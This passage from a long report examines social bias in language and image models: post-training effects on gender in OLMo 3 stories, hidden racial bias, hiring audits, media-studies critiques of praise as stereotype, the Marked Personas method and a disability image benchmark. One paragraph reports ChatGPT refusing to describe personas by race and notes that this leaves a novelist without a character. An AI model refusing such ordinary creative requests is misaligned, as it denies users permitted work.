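Those ten models had already been through post-training, so their stories can't show how the jobs ranked before it. Gadhia and colleagues examined this by comparing OLMo 3's checkpoints. They generated 19,200 short narratives about people in 15 occupations. The prompt stated the person's gender for half the narratives and left it to the model for the rest. When the model chose, the odds of a female worker were 3.14 times as high after the last stage as in the base model.

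The odds of an outcome are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If women make up 10% of the characters in a job, the odds that a character is a woman are 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. The table applies the final multiplier to four imaginary jobs.

| Female share before | Odds before | Odds × 3.14 | Female share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.35 | 26% |
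| 30% | 0.43 | 1.35 | 57% |
| 60% | 1.50 | 4.71 | 82% |
| 90% | 9.00 | 28.26 | 97% |

The share of women rises in every job, and the second job goes from mostly men to mostly women. But the order of the jobs stays the same, so Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings is 1. The odds that a character is a woman are 81 times as high in the last job as in the first, both before and after. The average share of women rises from about 48% to 66%, but a developer who reported only that would leave out which jobs the women hold.

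This example assumes that post-training multiplies the odds equally in every job. So does the regression that produced the figure of 3.14, which has a term for each training stage and each occupation but none for combinations of the two. It would have returned a single multiplier even if the odds had doubled for carpenters and quadrupled for engineers, so it can't prove that the ranking of jobs stayed the same.

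The share of women in each job, which the researchers plotted for every stage, is better evidence. Male-dominated occupations were the least likely to have a female worker at every stage. Across all stages combined, the odds that a worker was a woman were 8.21 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, but only 0.006 times as high for a carpenter as for an artist. The secretary's odds were more than a thousand times the carpenter's, a difference far larger than any effect of post-training. Gadhia and colleagues did not calculate a rank correlation between the stages, which would have shown how much the ranking changed.

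### Stories about women became less varied than stories about men

The other half of the experiment tested a different kind of stereotyping, in which a model writes very similar stories about every member of a group. The researchers generated ten narratives from each prompt at each setting, converted them into embeddings and measured the average distance between them. A larger distance means more varied content. The table shows the change in variety from the base model, in standard deviations, when the prompt stated the person's gender.

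| Training stage | Stories about men | Stories about women |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | +0.99 | +0.27 |
| Preferences between answers | +0.69 | +0.03 (not significant) |
| Tasks with checkable results | +0.84 | +0.13 (not significant) |

In the base model, stories about women were more varied than stories about men by 0.23 standard deviations. Adding the changes in the last row makes stories about men more varied by about 0.49. The base model's different prompt may have affected how varied its stories were, but that alone would not explain why stories about men and women diverged.

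This gap in favour of men did not appear when the model chose the gender itself. A diversity injection rule that changes "a programmer" to "a woman programmer" might therefore increase the number of women while narrowing the range of stories about them. This prediction is untested, because the researchers wrote their own prompts and did not use a rewriting rule. The distance measure also can't show what the similar stories have in common, which requires looking at the wording used about each group.

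### Did developers overcorrect on purpose?

Chen and colleagues suggest that developers trying to reduce bias may have calibrated their models to write about too many women. As a check, the researchers gave the same task to GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI built before intensive post-training became common. Men were the main characters in 82% of its stories. But GPT-2 XL is far smaller than GPT-4o and was trained on older data, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from post-training.

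The OLMo 3 study removes that problem by following a single model, but its results fit the theory less well. The base model, before any post-training, already produced a higher share of women than labour statistics show in nearly all of the 84 occupations considered. The first stage's training data had slightly more female words than male ones, but most of its mentions of the 15 chosen occupations referred to men. If the model had simply copied those mentions, its stories would have shifted towards men.

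*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of a previous OLMo model, found, by contrast, that the base model under-represented women in most jobs. In Dolma, the text the model was first trained on, only 28 of 220 occupations appeared more often with female words in sentences that mentioned both a gender and an occupation. Fine-tuning on example answers brought women's shares closer to the labour statistics, and further training on preferences pushed them above the statistics in most jobs. Manual jobs gained the fewest women, so the idea of "men's jobs" partly remained.

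The two base models had different training data, but the prompts may also have contributed to their opposite leanings. Thaler and colleagues had their base model continue neutral sentences about a worker's day. Gadhia and colleagues told OLMo 3 to fill in missing details and gave gender as an example, which may have led it to depart from its usual choice.

The older model's training data also suggests how the number of women could rise without anyone planning it. Its fine-tuning examples were 61% male. Its preference data consisted of pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Male words outnumbered female ones in both groups, but the imbalance was smaller among preferred answers (12.8%) than among rejected ones (20.4%). Preference training makes a model more likely to produce answers like the preferred ones and less likely to produce answers like the rejected ones, so it can push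 a model towards women even when most of the people in the data are men. The preferred answers might have been chosen for reasons unrelated to gender, such as being more detailed.

Safety training is another possible cause. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, examined about 110,000 safety examples in OLMo 3's fine-tuning data and found that 5.8% mentioned gender. These roughly 6,400 examples make up 0.3% of the full fine-tuning set, and some argue for women's equal standing. Developers who include such examples presumably want less discrimination, but that doesn't mean they want most fictional lawyers to be women.

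None of these studies retrained the model without those examples, or with balanced preference pairs, which would show whether either was responsible. There is strong evidence that post-training increases the number of women in the OLMo models' stories, but deliberate overcorrection is still only a guess at the cause.

### Does post-training hide bias or remove it?

If a model's stories include more women but keep the same ranking of jobs, post-training may have changed only the most visible associations. Researchers test for this by comparing overt bias, which appears when a prompt names a group, with covert or implicit bias, which appears when the prompt only hints at one.

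Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, used dialect as a hint of race. They showed language models tweets in African American English and standard American English, including 2,019 pairs with the same meaning, and asked what each writer was like. No prompt mentioned race. In hypothetical murder trials, the models chose the death penalty for 27.7% of defendants who used African American English and 22.8% of those who used standard English.

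To study post-training, the researchers compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, a later model that OpenAI had trained with human feedback. They scored each model's five strongest associations from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt named African Americans, the average rose from −0.22 to 1.05, and words such as "brilliant" and "passionate" replaced words such as "aggressive" and "lazy". When the prompt indicated race only through dialect, the average rose only slightly, from −1.15 to −1.03, and GPT-3.5's strongest associations still included "lazy" and "dirty".

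Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback teaches models to conceal racism. A more cautious reading is that the training changed how the model responds to a group's name but not how it responds to the group's dialect. The two models may also have differed in ways other than human feedback. Under either reading, the trained model would have passed a test that only names the group.

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) argues that post-training can even increase implicit bias. The study compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B. Explicit prompts asked whether the model agreed that "black" was related to negative words, guilt or weapons. Implicit prompts asked it to match "black" and "white" with such words and their opposites. Post-training cut explicit bias from 49.6% to 8.1%, but the score on the implicit test, where an unbiased model should get about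 50%, rose from 64.1% to 91.4%.

The researchers traced this to the double meaning of "black". In a smaller Llama 3 model, post-training led the model to represent the ambiguous words more as colours than as races, so it was less likely to apply what it had learned about racial bias. Replacing that representation with one taken from an explicitly racial phrase lowered the implicit score from 97.3% to 71.2%.

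This explanation also weakens the headline result. If the model reads "black" as a colour, matching it with guilt may reflect the colour's symbolism more than a belief about Black people. Prompts that mentioned colour produced almost the same score, 93.6%. When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the score was 38.5%, so the post-trained model matched the negative words with white names more often. The experiment shows that small changes in wording can reverse the apparent bias, but it is weaker evidence that post-training made the model more prejudiced against Black people.

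Newer research covers more groups. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) asked people and eleven language models to rate descriptions of invented individuals. In one task, German respondents rated how likely they would be to invite a prospective tenant to view a home, on a five-point scale. They rated trans women 0.21 points below men who were not trans. Four of the six post-trained models rated trans women 0.05 to 0.15 points above those men, and the other two showed almost no difference.

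The same models still gave stereotyped answers on BBQ, a multiple-choice test. Its ambiguous questions describe two people but give too little information to choose between them, so a model should answer "unknown". All eleven models chose the stereotyped person more often than the other person. Weeber and colleagues suggest that words such as "trans" trigger favourable answers learned in post-training, though they did not test this by examining the models' internals.

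Their account of post-training's effect on BBQ is less convincing. They write that base models were more biased than post-trained ones, but across their five matched pairs, bias fell only in the two Qwen pairs. It rose in Mistral 7B and Llama 8B and stayed the same in Llama 70B. The remaining bias also varied by group. In the post-trained Qwen models, bias scores were between 0.5 and 1.8 out of 100 for gender and between 17 and 28 for age.

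Bias on such tests can depend on a small part of a model. Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, looked for individual units, or neurons, that made stereotyped answers more likely in three post-trained models. Switching off these neurons cut the BBQ bias score from 0.39 to 0.29 in OLMo 3 and from 0.47 to 0.07 in Llama 3.1 8B. Post-training had therefore left stereotyped associations in these models. In Llama, switching off the neurons also lowered accuracy on tests of general ability, from 53% to 43%.

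Some models show little hidden bias, however. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) replaces the names of groups with characteristics that suggest them. Across the models tested, implicit bias was greater than explicit bias, but the closed commercial models had near-perfect accuracy and almost no measurable bias of either kind. They may have learned to handle both sorts of cue, or they may be good at recognising when a multiple-choice question can't be answered. A story has no "unknown" option, so a low bias score on this test doesn't rule out a stereotyped cast in the stories a model writes.

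### When models prefer to hire women

Hiring tests ask a model to choose between candidates rather than invent characters. A model that favours a woman for a carpentry job may still make most of its fictional carpenters men, so these tests can't replace the story experiments. They do show whether the shift towards women extends to hiring decisions.

Wang, Shen and Thaler gave 29 models pairs of fictitious résumés for 177 US occupations. Each résumé stated the candidate's gender, race and disability status. Post-trained models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, compared with a 4% advantage for women in experiments with human employers. The models also favoured Black candidates but penalised disabled ones.

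The researchers could test the matching base model for ten of the post-trained models, and found that post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%. The percentage is so large because the advantage started small, and the published figures imply a rise from about 2.6% to 13.5%. The base models also barely responded to the résumés. Post-training raised the weight of every qualification by 235% to 352%, so gender gained only about 10% to 50% relative to education, experience and skills. Much of the apparent amplification came from models learning to make the choice at all.

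Other audits have found mostly similar results. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reviews JobFair, an earlier audit that Gadhia and colleagues cited as a sign of overcompensation. Seven of the ten models in JobFair were biased against men in at least one of three industries. The review also describes an experiment in which ChatGPT reproduced the gendered language of job advertisements when it assessed candidates, so an advertisement's wording may affect which candidates benefit.

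Older and newer models have also differed in which gender they favour. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 13 models whether to call back men and women with matching profiles for real US job postings, using 48,048 pairs per model. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. Ten of the 12 later models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, although the smallest of these gaps is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

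The other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, showed no significant gap. Gao and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as a sign that post-training first reversed the old bias, then moved models towards neutrality as methods improved. Their audit can't confirm that history because it included only one model from 2023 and no base models for comparison. But GPT-5.4-mini's result shows that a post-trained model need not favour either sex in this task.

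## When praise is a stereotype: criteria from media and disability studies

Hofmann and colleagues found that when prompts named African Americans, GPT-3.5 produced words such as "brilliant" and "passionate", where GPT-3 had produced "aggressive" and "lazy". A sentiment test would count this as an improvement. Scholars of media and disability debated such changes long before chatbots existed, mostly in films, advertising and photographs. Many of them think praise can limit a group much as insults do, and evaluators could use their reasons to decide what to check besides positive wording.

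### Why a better image may not displace a stereotype

The British cultural theorist Stuart Hall wrote in 1997 that stereotypes take a few simple, vivid traits, reduce the person to them and fix them "without change or development to eternity" (quoted in Prysthon, 2016, *Stuart Hall, film studies and the cinema*). This definition does not require hostility, so a character who is always brave fits it as well as one who is always lazy.

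In a lecture from the same year, Hall discussed the most common remedy, replacing negative images with positive ones. He doubted that it could work reliably, because viewers' interpretations of an image vary with the context and change over time. He argued that the makers of favourable images can't permanently control how they are understood any more than the makers of hostile images can.

One of Hall's examples was a picture of the sprinter Linford Christie with the Union Jack around his shoulders after he won the Olympic 100 metres. Hall said that part of the picture's meaning comes from what it doesn't show, the white athlete many viewers expect a British champion to be. Similarly, one person who sees a generated picture of a Black surgeon may conclude that surgeons are often Black, while another sees an exception and keeps the old expectation. Hall thought nobody could prove one reading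 of an image correct, so a developer can't use his argument to predict how many viewers will react in each way.

His chapter on racial stereotypes, which Abdulaziz Dino Gidreta summarises, describes three ways to fight them:

- Reversal keeps the familiar roles but changes who fills them or how the audience judges them, as in revenge films with Black heroes.
- Adding positive images, in the spirit of "Black is Beautiful", celebrates what earlier images had disparaged. Hall thought this greatly expanded the range of Black people in popular culture, but he worried about treating all non-white cultures as a single "other".
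- Working from inside the stereotype uses the familiar image and makes it unstable, so that viewers can't settle into what they expected.

Prysthon's example of unstable expectations is *My Beautiful Laundrette*, a 1985 film in which the son of a Pakistani immigrant renovates a laundrette with a white friend who used to belong to a fascist group. The two become lovers, and the immigrant's son adopts the money-making ideals of Thatcher's Britain. This approach would be hard to turn into a rule for a generator, because a model that had to give every Pakistani character a surprising twist would soon repeat the twist until it became a trope.

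### Plastic representation

The media scholar Kristen Warner introduced the term "plastic representation" in a 2017 *Film Quarterly* article to describe visible diversity that has little effect on the characters. She calls the result a system of "box checking", as quoted on a University of Richmond course blog, *Plastic Representation*. For example, a producer may improve the numbers by casting a Black actor, though nothing in the role draws on the experience of being Black. Coconote's study notes on the article, *Critique of Superficial Diversity in Media* (2025), cite Jay-Z's video for "Moonlight", in which a Black cast performs a pastiche of the sitcom *Friends*.

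Diversity injection works much like this kind of casting, because software adds a word for race and leaves the rest of the request unchanged. The criticism also applies to methods that avoid attribute entanglement. Park and colleagues designed Entanglement-Free Attention to change a person's identity and nothing else, so a perfect score on their background test would mean the method had done exactly what Warner objects to. How much this matters depends on the output. A photograph of a doctor in a hospital can show little of the doctor's history, but a two-hour film script has room for that history, and one made with the same substitution could still leave it out.

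### Inspiration and the supercrip

The best-known criticism of praise in disability studies comes from the Australian comedian Stella Young's 2014 TEDxSydney talk, *I'm not your inspiration, thank you very much*. When she was 15, someone in her town wanted to nominate her for a community achievement award. Her parents pointed out that she hadn't achieved anything; she went to school, worked in her mother's hair salon and watched a lot of television. Years later, when she was training as a teacher, a pupil interrupted her lesson on defamation law to ask when she would start her motivational speech. He had only known wheelchair users as people who came to school to inspire the class.

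Young used "inspiration porn" for images such as one of a child running on prosthetic legs above the slogan "Your excuse is invalid". She chose the word "porn" because these images objectify disabled people for the benefit of nondisabled people, who can look at them and think their own lives could be worse. She accepted that strangers who called her inspiring meant it as a compliment, but thought the compliment depended on the belief that disability is bad and that living with it makes a person exceptional.

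She also thought such stories misidentify the obstacle. According to the social model of disability, which she supported, society disables people more than their bodies do. A story about a wheelchair user who heroically climbs a flight of stairs presents the body as the problem, when the building could have had a ramp. Young did not reject all admiration, and she admired the disabled person who had taught her to pick up dropped objects with barbecue tongs.

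The hero of the staircase story is what disability scholars call a supercrip, a disabled person who compensates with special skills or abilities. Anglesey (2020), in *Decoding Implicit Bias*, connects this figure to the myth that disabled people must overcome or compensate for their disabilities before others see them as good or productive. The *SuperCrip* entry on the study site 1Cademy credits Amit Kama with distinguishing two versions. Regular supercrips receive lavish praise for everyday tasks, while glorified ones climb mountains or win Nobel prizes. Both can hurt other disabled people by making them seem not to be trying hard enough.

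Sami Schalk, a disability studies scholar, argues that the term covers too many kinds of portrayal to be useful without further distinctions. She proposes treating the supercrip as a collection of narrative types, which different mechanisms produce in different media and genres. Study notes on her article, Knowt's *Reevaluating the Supercrip*, include a third type, the fictional character whose superpowers are related to a disability. They also list several of the mechanisms:

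- superlative language;
- scientific examination of the person's body or mind;
- comparison with a nondisabled norm;
- suppression of negative emotions;
- emphasis on individual qualities over social barriers.

This list is more useful to an evaluator than the label because two people can check a story for superlatives or missing emotions and compare their answers. The list also makes it harder to dismiss every favourable portrayal of a disabled person as a supercrip stereotype.

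### Stories and pictures that depend on a disability

A story can also use a disability without praising anyone. In *Narrative Prosthesis* (2000), David Mitchell and Sharon Snyder argued that literature often uses disabled characters as a crutch. The story introduces a character's difference, treats it as something that needs explaining, moves it to the centre of the plot and then resolves it, perhaps through a cure, a rescue or a death. Anglesey describes a similar pattern, "kill-or-cure", in which a disabled character must either die or be cured.

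A generated story about a blind lighthouse keeper could follow this pattern even in warm, respectful language. The keeper teaches a lonely boy to listen to the sea, then regains his sight in the last paragraph and weeps with joy. The plot depends more on his blindness than on anything else about him.

Rosemarie Garland-Thomson identified four conventions in photographs of disabled people. The table applies them to a generated picture of a chemistry teacher who uses a wheelchair.

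| Convention | How the viewer sees the person | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wondrous | With awe, as a marvel | The teacher poses on a mountain top at sunrise |
| Sentimental | With pity or protective warmth | A smiling pupil bends down to hold the teacher's hand |
| Exotic | From a distance, as something strange | Dramatic shadows make the chair and the teacher's legs the subject |
| Realistic | As an ordinary person | The teacher explains a reaction while the class takes notes |

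A sentiment classifier might rate the wondrous and sentimental pictures highest. Garland-Thomson did not consider the realistic picture a neutral record, since a photographer composes it too. According to the summary in *Staring* (Holmes, 2010), her later book describes staring as a social relationship with unequal power between the two sides. In a generated picture, then, camera angle and lighting are part of the portrayal, as well as who appears.

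Documentary makers have tried to avoid the supercrip trope. *Bypassing the Supercrip Trope in Documentary Representations of Blind Visual Artists* discusses *The Terry Fragments* (2018), a film about a blind painter. Its director shows painting as one everyday activity among many, without emphasising or hiding the artist's blindness.

### The case for favourable and incidental casting

Incidental casting puts a member of a group in a role without making the plot depend on that person's identity. Young's classroom story is a good argument for it. If her pupil had grown up with disabled teachers, doctors and manicurists, in real life and on television, he would have had less reason to expect a motivational speech. Hall also thought it very important to show people in a wider range of roles, though he doubted that positive images could displace stereotypes.

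Some evidence on audiences supports this reply. In the user studies that Smith and colleagues cite, skewed images changed viewers' beliefs about a group's real make-up, so a more accurate mix could presumably correct some of those beliefs. In 2006 Edward Schiappa, Peter Gregg and Dean Hewes published a survey of university students about *Will & Grace*, an American sitcom with gay men among its main characters. Students who watched it more often were less prejudiced against gay men, especially if they had little contact with gay people. But less prejudiced students may simply have chosen to watch it. Viewers of a sitcom also get to know its characters over many episodes, so a stranger in a generated picture may have no such effect.

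Critics of stereotypes also disagree about incidental casting. Warner could find a Black engineer plastic if the character's race never affects the story, while the director of *The Terry Fragments* might welcome a blind engineer in a similar role. These views are compatible if the character has substance. The engineer's race or blindness can affect a few scenes, as it would affect parts of a real working day, without being the reason the character exists.

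### Questions to ask of an output

An evaluator can turn these criticisms into four questions about a person in a generated story or picture.

1. Is the person there for someone else's benefit? Cross out everything that describes how other characters feel about the person. If almost nothing remains, the answer is probably yes.
2. Does the identity define the person? Remove it and see whether the praise still makes sense. Young's parents did this when they pointed out that their daughter had done nothing to earn an award.
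3. Does the person have a role and aims? Write down what the person wants and which events happen because of the person's decisions. In a picture, look for what the person is doing and whether anybody else is doing it for them.
4. Do the portrayals vary? Generate many outputs from the same prompt and compare the characters' personalities, circumstances and endings.

In one possible story about the chemistry teacher, a pupil who wants to give up on an exam sees the teacher struggle through a doorway, feels ashamed and decides to study. In another, the teacher suspects a colleague of faking lab results, misses a meeting because the lift is broken and has to find another way to raise the matter. The first teacher exists to motivate the pupil and seems to have no aims. The wheelchair affects the plot of the second story, but the problem the teacher has to solve is the suspected fraud.

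A single output can't answer the fourth question, because many real Black women are resilient. Evidence would be a difference in rates, such as a resilient main character in 70 of 100 stories about Black women and in 10 of 100 about white men.

The evaluator should also ask the other questions about characters from the unmarked group in stories from the same prompt, because mentors in fiction often exist to help the hero, whatever their identity, and a superhero story will exaggerate everyone's abilities. If white male mentors also have no aims of their own, the problem is how the model writes mentors in general.

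### How Marked Personas finds loaded words

Reading thousands of stories this way is slow, so researchers also compare word counts. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) introduces a method based on the linguistic idea of markedness, which doesn't need a list of stereotypes. English speakers tend to mention a person's identity when it differs from an assumed default, so a newspaper may write "a Black woman firefighter" but call a white man "a firefighter". The paper treats "white" and "man" as the unmarked groups because earlier studies found them to be the defaults in English web text.

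They then followed four steps:

1. They prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for personas, meaning descriptions of imaginary individuals, with prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." Five racial or ethnic groups and three genders made 15 combinations. With six prompts and 15 answers to each prompt from each model, this produced 15 × 6 × 15 × 2 = 2,700 personas.
2. They counted the words in the personas for each marked group and in those for the unmarked groups.
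3. For each word, they calculated a weighted log-odds ratio and divided it by its estimated standard error to get a z-score.
4. They kept words with a z-score above 1.96. For a combination such as Black women, a word had to pass in two comparisons, one with white personas and one with those of men.

The calculation, which comes from an earlier method called Fightin' Words, is:

δ = ln[(y₁ + a) / (n₁ + A − y₁ − a)] − ln[(y₂ + a) / (n₂ + A − y₂ − a)]

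z = δ / √[1/(y₁ + a) + 1/(y₂ + a)]

Here y₁ is the number of times the word appears in the marked group's personas, and n₁ is the total number of words in them. y₂ and n₂ are the same counts for the unmarked group. The word appears a times among the A words of the other personas in the dataset, which serve as a prior, or starting estimate of how common the word is. Adding the prior's counts to both groups' counts pulls the ratio towards no difference, which stops a few chance uses of a rare word from looking important.

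Suppose the personas of Black women, white people and men each contain 10,000 words, and the other personas contain 20,000. The counts in this table are invented.

| Word | Black women | White people | Men | Other personas | z against white people | z against men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| resilience | 40 | 4 | 6 | 20 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| graceful | 40 | 30 | 4 | 20 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| lighthouse | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

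The odds of "resilience" are 60/29,940 in the personas of Black women and 24/29,976 in those of white people. The ratio is about 2.5, with a natural logarithm of 0.92. The standard error is √(1/60 + 1/24), or 0.24, so z is 3.8. The word also passes the test against men, so it distinguishes Black women. "Graceful" passes only against men, because it is nearly as common in the white personas, which include white women. "Lighthouse" never appears in the unmarked personas, but three uses are too few to rule out chance.

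The cut-off of 1.96 is standard but not very strict for testing a whole vocabulary. If 2,000 words were equally common in both groups, about 50 would still pass in one comparison by chance. Words that score well above 1.96 are therefore safer evidence than words just above it.

The method also doesn't separate stereotypes from plain descriptions. It lists "Black" and "African" for Black personas, and "blonde" and "freckles" for white ones. People still have to choose the groups in advance and read the list to pick out the stereotypes.

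### What the 2,700 personas contained

None of the top words that Cheng and colleagues published had a negative sentiment score, so a filter for negative language would have let all of them through. On a scale from −1 to 1, the software they used gave the GPT-4 personas an average of 0.83 and the GPT-3.5 personas 0.93. The top words averaged only 0.05, so the software must have rated most of them close to neutral.

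The words still formed familiar patterns. "Petite" and "delicate" distinguished Asian women, "vibrant" and "curvaceous" distinguished Latina women, and Middle Eastern personas were disproportionately religious. GPT-4's list for white people contained "blue", "fair" and "freckles", but also "or", "could", "might" and "vary". The last four probably came from sentences that offered alternatives, such as saying that a person's eyes might be blue or green. If so, the model described white people as varied while it gave other groups a narrower range.

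"Resilience" and "resilient" appeared mainly in personas of Black women and, less often, other women of colour. Cheng and colleagues connect the words to the figure of the Strong Black Woman, which earlier studies had linked to psychological distress and poor health. They argue that expecting people to be resilient makes their hardship seem normal. Those health studies concern women who live with the expectation, so they don't show that reading a generated description harms anyone.

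The researchers also tried a conventional test with a published list of stereotypes about Black people. GPT-4's Black personas contained more words from the list than descriptions written by people, but only favourable or neutral ones such as "tall" and "athletic". Words such as "violent" and "lazy" never appeared. GPT-3.5's white personas contained more of the listed words than its Black ones. It described white men as tall and athletic too, so the test would count a description of a tall white man as a stereotype of Black people.

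The persona prompts encouraged descriptions of identity, so Cheng and colleagues also generated 30 stories for each of the 15 groups. Besides explicit identity words, the only significant words for unmarked groups were neutral ones such as "town" and "shop". Stories about marked groups, particularly women of colour, contained words such as "determined" and "dreams", and martial arts were typical of stories about Asians. The pattern therefore extended to the kind of text people ask chatbots to write.

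### Praising a group for what it was said to lack

Some of the distinctive words contradicted old stereotypes. In GPT-3.5's personas, "independent" was a top word only for women, and especially for Middle Eastern women. "Leader" and "powerful" were top words only for Black personas. Words such as "embrace" and "authentic" were distinctive only for nonbinary personas.

Cheng and colleagues argue that this kind of praise still sets the group apart. They use the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of relation, the principle that speakers should say what is relevant. If a speaker calls a woman independent but never says so about a man, listeners look for the reason it was worth mentioning, and the obvious one is an assumption that women usually depend on others.

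The argument works like Hall's reading of the Linford Christie picture, in which viewers compare what they see with what they expected. Because it depends on the contrast between groups, one alternative to deleting "independent" from every story about a woman is to have the model describe men and women as independent equally often. The word would then no longer set either group apart. But a reader of a single story can't see those rates and may still bring the old assumption to it.

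### Did mitigation produce the praise?

Cheng and colleagues conjecture that bias mitigation may have produced the contradictory words, since only groups that had historically lacked power and independence received them. OpenAI had not disclosed its methods, and the researchers had no version of either model without mitigation, so on the scale used for the other cases this evidence is graded as inference from output alone.

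They also suggest that the models may have learned from recent text, in which ethnic stereotypes are more frequent but less negative than they used to be, or that the people who rated answers during post-training may have overlooked favourable stereotypes. The closest criterion in a rating guide OpenAI had published was whether an answer "denigrates a protected class", and calling a Black woman resilient doesn't denigrate her. The researchers couldn't confirm that OpenAI had used this guide for the models they tested.

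Comparing a model's stories before and after mitigation could help to separate these explanations. Suppose that, before mitigation, a model writes 100 stories about Black women, of which 30 show an angry character, 30 a resilient one and 40 neither. If mitigation only removes the angry stories, 30 of the remaining 70 are resilient, or 43%. The stereotype is more common than before, but the ratio of resilient stories to those with neither trait is still 3 to 4. If mitigation instead turns every angry character into a resilient one, 60 of the 100 stories are resilient, and the ratio rises to 3 to 2. Raters who penalised only insults would tend to produce the first result, while training examples full of resilient Black women could produce the second.

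Refusing to answer is another possible mitigation. ChatGPT often responded to four of the six persona prompts by saying that it was a language model and could not describe people by race. Cheng and colleagues recommend further study of refusal, since it avoids the stereotype. But it also leaves the user without a character, which doesn't help a novelist who wants a Black woman in her book.

### Names, interviews and newer models

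The wording of the prompt can reduce marked language without any change to the model. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, tested this on five open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families, all newer than the GPT-4 version in the 2023 study. They varied two parts of the prompt:

- How it signalled identity: a plain label ("a Hispanic woman"), a label with its category ("a person of gender female") or a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia").
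- How it assigned the role: a direct instruction ("You are..."), a request to think of such a person, or an interview in which the persona had already answered questions about race and gender.

The models wrote self-descriptions and short social media biographies for 15 groups, and the researchers counted marked words with the 2023 method. In all five models, names and the interview format produced the fewest marked words in self-descriptions. They also reduced the differences between groups. For Llama 3.3 70B, the regression implies a standard deviation across groups of about 14 marked words with a plain label and a direct instruction. Switching to names lowers it to about 8, and switching to the interview format to 9.

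The old vocabulary persisted, however. When Lutz and colleagues combined the results from all the prompts, "resilience" was still among the ten most frequent marked words for Black women, Black men and Black nonbinary people. "Independent" was on the list only for Middle Eastern women. Larger models didn't necessarily produce fewer marked words. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B had the most, and the small OLMo 2 7B had the fewest. These models came from different developers than GPT-3.5, so the pattern is less likely to be peculiar to OpenAI's methods, but the results don't show whether the developers' mitigations, their training data or both were responsible.

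Fewer marked words can also mean that the model didn't portray the intended identity. Some surnames that are common among Black Americans led models to describe people living in France, including a history enthusiast from Paris called Mr. Jeanbaptiste. A persona like this would contain little stereotyped language about Black Americans because it doesn't describe a Black American.

A second test by Lutz and colleagues helps check for this. They had the models answer opinion survey questions as members of eight groups, then measured how far the answers were from those of real Americans in each group. For OLMo 2 7B, the average distance with a plain label fell from 0.14 to 0.12 when they replaced the direct instruction with an interview. Random answers scored 0.25. The interview format reduced marked wording and also made the persona's opinions slightly more realistic. Names improved the wording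 too, but left the distance at 0.14, so the opinions were no more realistic.

These results matter for diversity injection because it usually adds a plain label such as "Black woman" to the prompt, and in this experiment plain labels produced more marked words than names did. A rewriting rule could add a name such as "Ms. Washington" instead, but a name may not convey the intended identity, and the study did not test rewritten requests for stories. Names may also leave hostile associations in place, as dialect did when Hofmann and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, so a tester who removes the label should check for insults as well as praise.

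## What tests of disability portrayals show

Developers designed most of the mitigations described so far to change how models show race and gender. Testing how models show disability is a good way to find what those mitigations leave unchanged, or change without anyone checking. Testers can also count how often models use the stock image of disability, a person in a wheelchair.

### Wheelchairs in 17 image models

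In *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff (2026) built a benchmark, INCLUDE-BENCH, from 352 prompts. The simplest is "photo of a person". Most of the others describe the person as disabled, impaired, mobility impaired, blind, deaf, deafblind or mute, while the rest mention no impairment and serve as a comparison. Many prompts of both kinds add an age, race, gender, place or activity. The researchers collected 20 images per prompt from each of 17 models, 119,680 in total. Fifteen models were open, and the other two came from Google and OpenAI.

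Software cropped each picture to the largest person in it, sorted the crops into ten groups of similar images and captioned them. In two groups, "wheelchair" was among the most common caption words. Going by the published make-up of those two groups, they contain about 81% of the pictures for the prompt "mobility impaired" and 73% of those for "disabled". Every model produced mostly wheelchair images for both prompts.

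A wheelchair is a reasonable way to depict someone described as "mobility impaired", though a cane or a prosthetic leg would be too. It is harder to defend as the usual way to depict someone described as "disabled". According to US figures that Lichtenberg and colleagues cite, 28.7% of adults have a disability and 12.2% have a mobility impairment. Even if everyone with a mobility impairment used a wheelchair, wheelchair users would make up only 43% of disabled adults.

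The wording mattered a great deal. Only about 15% of the pictures for "impaired" fell into the two wheelchair groups. Most of the rest were in groups that also contained many pictures of blind, deaf or non-disabled people, so the models may have left out the disability as well as the wheelchair.

The pictures also varied less when the prompt mentioned a disability. The researchers measured variety with the Vendi score, which behaves like a count of clearly different pictures:

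Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The λs are the eigenvalues of a table of similarities between the pictures, divided by the number of pictures. Twenty identical pictures score 1. Two sets of ten score 2 if the pictures within each set are identical and the sets have nothing in common. The two wheelchair groups scored 1.96, the lowest of the ten groups, and the most varied group scored 2.86. Groups of similar pictures naturally score low, but "disabled" and "mobility impaired" also produced the least varied pictures when the researchers compared prompts directly.

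The wheelchair pictures also matched the prompt best, according to CLIP, a model that compares images with text. A developer who tries to mitigate bias by generating several candidates and keeping the one with the highest CLIP score would therefore tend to keep wheelchair pictures and discard less familiar portrayals.

### Who appears as disabled

To see which people the models showed as disabled, Lichtenberg and colleagues divided each identity's frequency under a disability prompt by its frequency under prompts with no impairment. The table gives some of these ratios, where 1 means no change.

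| Identity | "Mobility impaired" | "Disabled" | "Blind" | "Mute" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
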